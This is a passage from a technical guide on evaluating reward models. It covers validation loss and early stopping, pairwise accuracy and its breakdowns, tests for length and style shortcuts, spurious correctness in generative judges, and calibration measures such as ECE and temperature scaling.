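Early stopping also interacts with the learning-rate schedule. Many trainers lower the learning rate gradually, as the InstructGPT researchers did with a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak rate. If a trainer sets that schedule for three passes but keeps the checkpoint from the end of the first, the rate at that point is still about 78% of its peak. A one-pass run that completes its schedule may give a better model, so it is worth running one before deciding whether a single pass is enough.

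Another approach is to soften the labels during training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) repeatedly updates the labels using the model's predicted probabilities, which weakens the pressure to keep widening margins. The training loss is then hard to interpret, because it can fall due to changes in the labels as well as changes in the model's predictions.

### What to log beside the loss

The most useful addition to the loss curves is the distribution of margins on the training and validation sets, for instance the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the training margins keep growing and the lowest validation margins become more negative, the model is becoming more confident in its mistakes. At a margin size of 3, one wrongly ranked pair adds as much loss as 63 correctly ranked ones, so a few confident errors can account for most of a rise in validation loss that appears to affect the whole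 set.

A trainer should also log the scale of the scores, for example the average absolute margin on a fixed set of pairs. The scale is comparable only within a run or between runs with the same setup. *RewardBench 2* notes that reward models can have very different score ranges, so it converts scores to ranks before comparing models.

The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss on a batch changes with the parameters. A sudden jump can mean corrupted data or a learning rate that is too high, but it can also accompany a drop in the loss. In Verhoeven and colleagues' runs, the two occurred together at the epoch boundaries, when the model started seeing the same pairs again. Wang and colleagues saw a similar combination in their largest model after about 12.6 million comparisons, but within a single pass through the data. They call it a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had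 found a more general representation of preferences. They may be right, but they saw this only once, in one run, and a change in the data at that point could also explain it. The validation loss helps distinguish these cases, since it should also drop if the model has learned something general.

An average loss can hide large differences between groups of comparisons, so trainers should break the validation loss down by data source and by obvious features such as length. Wang and colleagues divided their validation set by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where people preferred the longer response, but only 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Nearly all the later improvement came from the second group. A trainer who saw only the average could have thought the model had partly learned to judge quality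 when it mostly favoured length.

Several runs with different random seeds show how much the curves vary by chance, which helps in judging whether a small improvement comes from a new setting. Models with similar curves can still behave differently, as Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-16 results showed.

### When two losses can't be compared

Many trainers add a penalty to the preference loss, and their software may plot only the total. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, for example, trains with a term based on the square of each score. In the table, the penalty is λ times the average squared score, where λ sets its strength. The table shows the common margin size that minimizes the total for the earlier four pairs, assuming that the two scores in each pair are equally far above and below zero.

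| Strength of penalty, λ | Best margin size | Preference loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.567 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.624 | 0.651 |

Accuracy is 75% in every row. A weak penalty raises the loss only slightly and keeps the margins from growing without limit, so the validation curve tends to turn upward later or less steeply. A strong penalty leaves the model underconfident, and its loss stays high however long it trains. The centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used applies instead to the sum of the two scores. That sum is zero in this example, so the penalty adds nothing to the loss and doesn't shrink the margins. With either penalty, the trainer should plot the preference loss separately from the penalty.

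Soft labels raise the lowest loss a model can reach. With *label smoothing*, the trainer replaces a label of 1 with, say, 0.9, so widening a margin beyond ln 9, about 2.2, increases the loss. A model that fits these labels perfectly has a loss of 0.325. *Command A* uses a label of 0.999 for the most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for trusted ties. The lowest possible loss is 0.008 on those comparisons and 0.693 on the ties, so adding ties to the data raises the loss of even a perfect model.

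Some losses require a wider margin when the annotator's preference was strong. If the required gap is 1, a pair with a margin of 1.2 has a loss of 0.60 instead of 0.26. A trainer can compare runs that use different training losses by computing the plain preference loss on the same validation set with its original labels. Losses on different datasets are still not comparable, because annotators may disagree more on one than on the other.

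### How preference loss changes with data and model size

In language modelling, the loss falls predictably as the model and dataset grow, roughly as a power law. Wang and colleagues tested whether preference loss does the same. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on votes from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and measured the loss on 12 test sets from elsewhere. The results depended on what the test was about:

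- On adversarial tests, where the worse response was well written but contained an error, was incomplete or missed the question, the loss fell as a power law at every model size.
- On tests with checkable answers, such as coding, mathematics and knowledge questions, the loss fell consistently only for the 72-billion-parameter model. The smallest model improved on none of them. The middle one improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder tests.
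- On subjective preferences, from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every size.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some labels still favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

Neither growing overconfidence nor the style features the researchers measured can fully explain the plateau. The main curves use the raw loss, which overconfidence can raise by enlarging the margins without changing the ranking. But when the researchers refitted the scale of the margins and controlled for style, more training data still didn't help, although the 72-billion-parameter model then mostly did better than the 7-billion one. A conflict between StackExchange voters' preferences and those of the test annotators seems likely, and the researchers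 suspect one too.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a much cleaner trend, but for a different task. Its models learn to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy, which requires no human judgment. Across five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was close to 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) for N parameters. By this formula, a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. The formula also lets the loss approach zero as models grow, which can't happen for human preferences because people disagree. The result shows that this kind of network and loss can scale smoothly, but not that larger models trained this way will predict human preferences better.

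Returns can also diminish when the labels are consistent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold reward model to supply the preferences and fitted its results to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fitted curve describes the reward gained by optimization, not preference loss, so it can't be used to forecast a validation loss curve.

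### Stopping on loss or on accuracy

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often earlier than the one with the highest accuracy, so the trainer has to choose between them. One reason to use loss is that it depends on the size of every margin, so it can show a change before any pair switches from right to wrong. It also takes confident errors into account, which matter in reinforcement learning because the policy's odds of giving one response over another grow exponentially with the margin.

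A trainer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may reject one that ranks responses better just because its scores are too large, which is the argument for picking by accuracy instead. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which response best-of-n chooses. In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty, so the trainer can undo it by doubling β. But accuracy counts a pair with a margin of −0.01 and one with a margin of −4 as equally wrong, and detecting a one-percentage-point gain takes thousands of comparisons.

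A rising validation loss is a more serious warning for a reward model than for a model that generates text. A text generator's loss measures how well it predicts someone else's wording, and its answers can improve while that loss rises. The InstructGPT researchers trained their supervised models, which learn to imitate written answers, for 16 passes over the data. Validation loss was already getting worse after one pass, but further passes improved both the scores the reward model gave the outputs and the human ratings. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained on worked reasoning also kept getting more accurate on later tests as validation loss rose. A reward model's validation loss is much closer to a measure of its actual job, and in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments further passes made its accuracy worse too.

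The rescaled loss avoids the main weakness of each measure. It doesn't change when all the scores grow by the same factor, which the trainer can undo, but it still rises when the model becomes especially confident in its mistakes. A sensible default is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest rescaled loss, fitting the rescaling constant on half of the validation prompts and measuring the loss on the other half. If a different checkpoint is the most accurate, it is worth keeping too, so that the trainer can test both on fresh comparisons.

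## Measuring held-out accuracy and finding what lies behind it

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons with a positive margin, meaning the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) calls reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for how good the final chat model will be. But two reward models with the same accuracy can be right on different pairs, or on the same pairs for different reasons.

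### Ties and tests with more than two responses

Guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%. If a reward model gives both responses the same score, the tie should count as half a correct answer. Otherwise a broken model that scores every response the same would get either 100% or 0%, even though it is no better than guessing. Ties are common enough to matter because many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two scores that should differ by 0.05 often come out equal.

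Annotators can also label a pair as a tie. Neither ranking of a tied pair is right or wrong, so a trainer should leave the pair out of the pairwise accuracy, but it can still show whether the model has a strong preference where it shouldn't. *RewardBench 2* includes prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and part on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.0 and brown 0.8. Both correct answers outrank the incorrect one, but a policy trained on these scores would gain five times as much reward by switching from green to red as by switching from brown to green.

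On its other subsets, *RewardBench 2* gives the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones, and measures how often the correct one gets the highest score. Guessing would achieve 25% accuracy, and results look low compared with pairwise accuracy. For example, if the model's scores contain normally distributed noise, a model that ranks the correct response above any single incorrect one 80% of the time will rank it above all three about 61% of the time. This is higher than 80% cubed (51%) because all three comparisons use the correct response's score, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

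### What an average hides

Suppose a test set has 700 easy pairs, in which one response is clearly bad, and 300 close pairs, in which both are good.

| | Easy pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 80% | 64% | 75.2% |
| Later checkpoint | 88% | 56% | 78.4% |

The later checkpoint is 3.2 points more accurate overall but 8 points less accurate on close pairs. Close pairs become more common as the policy improves and stops writing clearly bad responses. If nine pairs in ten were close, the earlier checkpoint would score 65.6% and the later one 59.2%, so a trainer who picked the later one for its overall accuracy would have picked the worse one.

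To identify close pairs for this breakdown, a trainer can ask annotators how strongly they prefer the response they chose. The annotators for *Llama 2* had four options, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's reward models were most accurate on the "significantly better" pairs, and their accuracy fell gradually as the responses became more alike. This is partly because close pairs have a lower noise ceiling, so each level of preference needs its own ceiling. Without such ratings, a trainer can group pairs by how similar the two texts are. Frick and colleagues report accuracy separately for similar responses.

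*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports accuracy by domain. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, but only 66.3% at checking whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as not using the letter u. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model acting as a judge, and a Skywork model built on Gemma 2 had almost the same average, at 75.4% and 75.3%. On precise instructions, Claude scored 54.4% and the Gemma-based model 37.5%. On prompts with several correct answers, the Gemma-based model scored higher, with 81.8% to Claude's 67.2%. The instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so each of its scores has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, but the 17-point gap between these two models is probably real.

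A benchmark's overall score also depends on how it averages its domains. *RewardBench 2* gives its six domains equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. A trainer whose users mostly ask for code or advice should weight the domains to match.

### Tests for shortcuts

A reward model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a feature that goes along with good responses in the data without making them good. The simplest test compares the model with a rule that always picks the longer response. If people preferred the longer response in 62% of the test pairs, this rule scores 62%, and a reward model that scores 68% beats it by only 6 points. The trainer should then split the test set by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, as *WorldPM* does. A model that averages about 68% might be right 80% of the time when people preferred the longer response, but only 48%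 of the time when they preferred the shorter one.

An accuracy below 50% on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model is flawed. Suppose that for every pair, 62% of annotators would pick the longer response. The most accurate ranking then always picks the longer one, so it gets every pair wrong where the label favors the shorter one. Controlled tests are needed to tell whether length itself is driving the scores.

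Training a second reward model on the same comparisons with the prompts deleted shows how well the responses alone predict the labels. This model will usually beat 50% accuracy for legitimate reasons, since gibberish and arithmetic mistakes are bad whatever the user asked. A prompt-free model that nearly matches the full one, for example with 68% accuracy against 72%, is worrying because training on such data does little to teach a reward model to use the prompt.

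To check whether the finished reward model uses the prompt, the trainer can pair each preferred response with a good response to a different prompt and score both under the original prompt. The on-topic response should score higher nearly every time.

Another test measures accuracy only on pairs matched for length and format, such as two lists or two prose passages with lengths within 10% of each other. Accuracy may drop a little because matched responses also tend to be closer in quality. A fall towards 50% is concerning if annotators still agree with each other about as often as on other pairs.

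Rewriting a response gives the trainer more control than selecting pairs. For example, the trainer can change the length, tone or formatting while keeping the meaning. If preferred responses typically score 1.2 higher than rejected ones, and adding bullet points raises the score by 0.6 on average, then bullet points have half the effect of a typical difference in quality. A consistent shift in one direction is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the number of rankings that flip, because any rewrite will flip some close pairs at random.

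The opposite kind of edit keeps the style and introduces an error, such as a wrong date, a flipped sign in a calculation or a missing "not". The model should score the original higher almost every time, and a rate near 50% means it doesn't detect that kind of error. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a model that is insensitive to all small changes will pass the first test and fail the second.

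### The biases that persist in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The OpenAssistant model scored 26.4% on *RewardBench 2*, about the same as guessing.

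To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long its explanation is. Each problem had a concise correct solution, an incorrect solution of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one. The verbose rewrites averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

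| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's high score of 83.7% came mostly from rewarding length, since the model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The language model that wrote the verbose versions has only 8 billion parameters and may have added mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

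The correlation between length and score is misleading for the Allen AI model. With correctness held fixed, the model penalized length more than any of the others did. Yet across the responses in *RewardBench 2*, the correlation was +0.37, which on its own suggests a preference for long answers. Longer responses in a benchmark can differ from shorter ones in many ways, including quality.

The correction works on the model's internal representation of a response, the vector h from which the last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose correct solutions, subtracted its average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting direction p stands for verbosity. They then replaced h with

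h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything along that direction. If the score is w · h, the correction lowers it by α(p · h)(p · w), so it amounts to subtracting an estimate of how much verbosity contributed. It requires no retraining. On the maths problems it removed most of the gap for three of the newer models, but its effect on Skywork Llama 8B was not statistically significant.

The researchers tested four other biases:

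- **Uncertainty.** They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer had this prefix and the incorrect one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The correction reduced the penalty to under 2 points for every model and slightly reversed it for two of them.
- **Position.** They moved the correct answer between options A and D in the question. On maths questions, accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 7.6 to 27.7 points. The correction reduced this from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but did nothing for Skywork Llama 8B.
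- **Agreement with the user.** They took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Familiar style.** They measured how typical each response was of ten language models and correlated this with its score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model.

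The correction failed on agreement with the user. On the BigBench benchmark, it cut Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model accepted a correct suggestion after being wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent excessive and useful agreement in much the same direction, so removing one removes the other. They didn't find a correction for style either. The style result is the hardest to interpret, because responses typical of a stronger language model may deserve higher scores.

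The correction needs tuning even where it works. The researchers also labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions they got right. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the full correction raised the correlation between favouring confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though a half-strength correction did no harm.

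The length correction lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. That loss is well below the 5 points the statistical test for harm allowed, though 5 points is a generous margin. In best-of-64 selection on new maths problems, the correction raised the share of correct answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Most of the evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, so it is less clear how well the correction works on creative writing or advice.

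A correction can also move a bias to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The responses got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their starting levels. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution, including accuracy, can show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature. Finding out requires responses from the policy after optimization.

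### When a shortcut reflects a real preference

Calling length a bias might be a mistake. A longer answer often contains more information, and people may want the extra detail. If so, a reward model that favours longer answers has learned a real preference of its annotators, and removing it would make the model worse. The newer models tend to choose short wrong solutions over long correct ones, which suggests that overcorrection is a practical risk.

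Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot identify the reward function behind people's choices, because many different functions explain the same comparisons. For example, if longer responses in the data are usually more informative, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards information will make nearly the same predictions.

An experiment with human annotators can test whether a reward model that favors longer responses has learned a shortcut or the annotators' own preference. The trainer takes a set of responses, lengthens some without adding information, and adds useful information to others without changing their length. Annotators compare each edited response with the original, and the reward model scores the same pairs. If annotators prefer the padded version 50% of the time and the model prefers it 80% of the time, the model has learned a shortcut.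 If both prefer it about 70% of the time, the model has learned what the annotators like.

Checking where the preference appears also helps. People tend to want a long answer when they ask for an essay and a short one when they ask who the president is. A reward model that gives the same bonus for length in both cases is probably not tracking what people want.

Annotators may prefer padded answers out of a habit they would reject on reflection. If the preference disappears when specialists with more time relabel the pairs, it probably came from hurried reading. If it persists, the developer has to decide whether to satisfy it, and no measurement can settle that. Fein and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting a modest standard, under which a reward model may be sensitive to length as long as length doesn't make it prefer an incorrect answer. This standard is hard to dispute, but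 it applies only where answers can be checked.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

*Generative reward models* write a judgment before they give a verdict or a score, so a trainer can read their stated reasons. They often reach the correct verdict for unsound reasons, because a bad argument has a good chance of ending in the right verdict when there are only two. If a model reasons soundly on half of all pairs and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 75%, but a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that correct answers with unsound reasons are common in preference judgments but very rare in mathematics, where so many answers are possible that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one.

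*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements, with a limit of 100 characters, for a product called Tips. An expert preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 had checked the name and the length, while o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for claiming to be under 100 characters, and gave none of the expert's four reasons.

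Wang, Liu and colleagues measured what share of the human experts' reasons each of 19 language models recovered when it could list five of its own. The best model recovered only about 40%. Although o3-mini and o3 had similar accuracy, o3-mini's share was almost half of o3's. A model can have a good reason that the expert didn't write down, so a low share is not always a fault, but unwritten reasons can hardly explain such a large difference between two models judging the same pairs.

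*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) defines *spurious correctness* as the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons fail to match a reference judgment. The paper compares two generative reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written explanations. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B therefore gave a correct verdict with matching reasons on only 30.6% of all pairs, and Qwen3-14B on 44.5%.

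Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the reasons are wrong, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, rewards the model only when both the verdict and the reasons are right. It raised accuracy to 76.3% and reduced spurious correctness to 29.2%.

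These figures depend heavily on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference judgments and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. For two of the three datasets, it wrote the references after seeing the correct label, so they may be justifications of a known answer. For HelpSteer3, it combined human annotators' explanations, which makes those results more trustworthy. Gemini 3 Pro also had by far the lowest spurious correctness of any model on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, which suggests the measure partly rewards reasoning like Gemini's.

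Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the problem during training in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Their reward models write a list of criteria, judge which response is better on each one, and give an overall verdict. A separate model, the *probe*, judges one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict. When the researchers stopped rewarding agreement with the probe, the reward for correct overall verdicts kept growing while agreement on the criteria fell sharply. A model that has settled on response A can rate A better on every criterion, and a reward based only on the overall verdict won't penalize it.

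The sharp fall probably exaggerates the damage. The probe and the reward model both first learned from the same teacher model's evaluations, so some of the growing disagreement may only reflect the reward model moving away from its teacher. The decline was smaller when measured against references derived from human feedback. Training on verdicts alone lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, while overall accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%. With all of Chen and colleagues' added supervision, overall accuracy was 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria was 65.8%.

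Matching reasons don't prove that a model used them, because it can generate a plausible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. A trainer can test this by editing the responses. If a model's explanation for choosing A is that B contains a calculation error, correcting the error should weaken its preference for A. If the preference stays as strong, but removing A's bullet points changes the verdict, the formatting mattered more than the stated reason.

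## Checking whether predicted preference probabilities are calibrated

Accuracy counts each comparison as right or wrong, however large the margin. But the margin implies a probability, σ(margin), that an annotator prefers one response to the other. A reward model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often annotators prefer those responses. For example, in pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.70, annotators should prefer that response 70% of the time.

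One label per pair is enough to check calibration, because the check compares averages over many pairs. Calibration matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which pairs need a second label. If the model were overconfident, too few pairs would go back to the annotators.

### Building a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots how often the model is right against how confident it is. To build one, a trainer takes these steps:

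1. Compute the margin on every held-out comparison. The model's confidence is σ(|margin|), the probability it gives to whichever response it scores higher. It always lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Sort the comparisons into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of comparisons the model ranks correctly.
4. Plot the share against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

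Suppose a test set has 1,000 comparisons, and every comparison in a bin has the same confidence.

| Comparisons | Confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.55 | 54% | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 66% | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 80% | 0.12 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.052.

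The model's accuracy is 65.4%, and its average confidence is 70.6%. Here the difference between them equals the ECE, because the model is overconfident in every bin. If it were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the two averages could be equal even with a high ECE.

Part of any ECE is sampling noise. The formula uses absolute gaps, so random gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. With these bins and confidences, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.018 on average. With ten bins of 100 comparisons each, all with confidences near 0.70, the average would be about 0.037. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of comparisons and bins. In the example, only the 12-point gap is clearly real, at about five standard errors. The 4-point gap is 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance.

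### A perfect ECE from a useless model

Now suppose a second model gets the same comparisons right but gives every pair a confidence of 0.654. All 1,000 comparisons fall into one bin, where the confidence matches the accuracy exactly, so the ECE is zero. But easy and hard pairs get the same confidence, so the probabilities can't be used to choose which pairs to relabel.

Two other measures detect this. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the ranking is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *log loss* is the average of −log σ(margin), the same quantity as the validation loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

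| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.052 | 0.220 | 0.641 |
| Same confidence for every pair | 0 | 0.226 | 0.645 |

Both measures favour the original model despite its overconfidence. The Brier score shows why, because each bin's contribution splits into two parts:

(confidence − share correct)² + share correct × (1 − share correct).

The first part penalizes miscalibration. The second part is small when the model separates pairs it nearly always gets right from pairs where it is close to guessing. Miscalibration worsens the original model's score by 0.005, while separating the pairs improves it by 0.012.

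A few confident errors can dominate the log loss, but they affect the Brier score less because it can't exceed 1 on any comparison. Both are worth reporting alongside the ECE, which is easier to read but can be zero even if the reward model has learned nothing about individual pairs.

### The pair-ordering mistake

Preference datasets usually store each comparison with the preferred response first. If a trainer gives standard calibration software the predicted probability that the first response wins, with a label of 1 when it did, every label will be 1. The observed frequency will then be 100% in every bin, even for pairs where the model predicted a probability of 0.2. Only a model that gives every preferred response a probability of 1 will look calibrated.

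In the example, this mistake raises the ECE from 0.052 to 0.40. If the trainer made every margin very large without changing the ranking, the miscalculated ECE would fall to 0.346, the share of comparisons the model gets wrong. Choosing checkpoints by this number would therefore favour the most overconfident ones.

Shen and colleagues describe the problem and recommend including each comparison twice, once with the preferred response first and the label 1, and once with it second and the label 0. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.8, the copies go into the bins for 0.8 and 0.2. The other remedy is to bin by the model's confidence, as in the steps above. Both methods give the same ECE if the bins below 0.5 mirror those above it.

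Including both orders of each pair changes the diagram by making the curve symmetric about the point (0.5, 0.5). According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, an overconfident model's curve is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped.

Including both orders can also hide miscalibration if there is an odd number of equal bins, because the middle bin then straddles 0.5. With five bins, a pair with a probability of 0.58 and its reversed copy at 0.42 both fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Their labels and probabilities both average 0.5, so the gap is zero whatever the model's accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.58 on every pair would have an ECE of 0, although it is badly underconfident. With ten bins, the ECE would correctly be 0.32.

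The reversed copy of each comparison adds no new evidence, so the trainer should compute error bars from the original number of comparisons. The Brier score and log loss can be computed without the reversed copies, because reversing a pair changes both the probability and the label and leaves the penalty the same.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides every margin by the same positive number T, the temperature:

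calibrated probability = σ(margin / T).

A T above 1 moves the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The trainer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out comparisons. This is the same calculation as the rescaled validation loss, with 1/T as the multiplying constant. That loss corrects for the growth of margins during training.

In the example, the best T is about 1.66, which changes the three confidences to 0.53, 0.62 and 0.81. The shares correct stay at 54%, 66% and 80%. The ECE falls from 0.052 to 0.018, which is no more than sampling noise would produce for a perfectly calibrated model, and the log loss falls from 0.641 to 0.619. The middle group was 4 points overconfident and is now almost 4 points underconfident. A single T can't correct every bin, and the 300 most confident comparisons dominate the fit because their errors add the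 most to the log loss.

Temperature scaling divides each margin by a positive number, which never changes the margin's sign, so the rankings and the 65.4% accuracy stay the same. Like any rescaling of the scores, it doesn't improve the policy if the developer already tunes the KL penalty. In general, a low ECE is only weakly linked to low regret.

A single temperature T also cannot correct errors that differ between kinds of pairs. If a reward model is overconfident about code and underconfident about advice, T will be a compromise between the two. Fitting a separate T for each domain would help only if each domain has enough labels.

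T must be fitted on comparisons that were not in the training data. A network can be extremely confident about pairs it has memorized and still be right, so fitting T on those pairs could make an overconfident model more overconfident. The ECE should be measured on a third set of prompts, because T was chosen to suit the pairs it was fitted on.

Fitting T doesn't take many labels because it is a single number. With margins like those in the example, 1,000 independent comparisons give a 95% confidence interval for T of about 1.4 to 2.0, and 500 give about 1.3 to 2.2. Either interval is narrow enough to show that the model is overconfident.

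A temperature can also represent annotator noise. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, multiply the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model by a factor that represents how reliably an annotator chooses the better option. A low factor, like a high T, means that the annotator's choices are closer to random. The labels alone can't distinguish smaller differences in reward from noisier annotators, because both predict the same choices.

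### Measured calibration of reward models

Early evidence on calibration was encouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They grouped predictions into ten bins by confidence, and the calibration curves lay close to the diagonal. Larger models and those trained on more data were better calibrated. However, disagreement among the models was a poor guide to error, so overall probabilities can be good even when estimates of epistemic uncertainty are not.

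But these models had little room to be overconfident. The largest was right on about 65% of test comparisons, and a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so most of its predicted probabilities had to be close to 50%. The result is weaker evidence about current reward models, which are often much more accurate and produce larger margins.

Shen and colleagues found worse calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.183, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and tested it on RewardBench. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the ECE fell to 0.086, but the model also became less accurate on UltraFeedback's own evaluation set.

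Bad labels appear to improve calibration here because they shrink the margins. If 90% of annotators prefer a response and the experimenter flips 30% of labels, only 66% of the labels will favour it. A model that learns this becomes less confident, which partly cancels its overconfidence on the clean test labels. A model that was already well calibrated would have become underconfident, and its ECE would have risen. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust ECE as a measure of data quality. It doesn't justify adding noise, because temperature scaling also shrinks margins, without the loss of accuracy.

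More recent calibration results are better. *RewardUQ* shows reliability diagrams for reward models built on Qwen3 networks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, also trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. Each had an ECE below 0.1. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones. But before testing, the researchers had discarded any training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation comparisons, so the results show that good calibration is achievable with some tuning, not that it is typical.

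*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared the calibration of many reward models on the four-response prompts in *RewardBench 2*. It calculated the probability that each response is best by dividing exp(its score) by the sum of exp(score) over all four responses. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first response a probability of 0.61. Against the second response alone, its probability would be 0.73.

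Models with higher accuracy on the benchmark tended to have lower ECE. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two domains. In mathematics, a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

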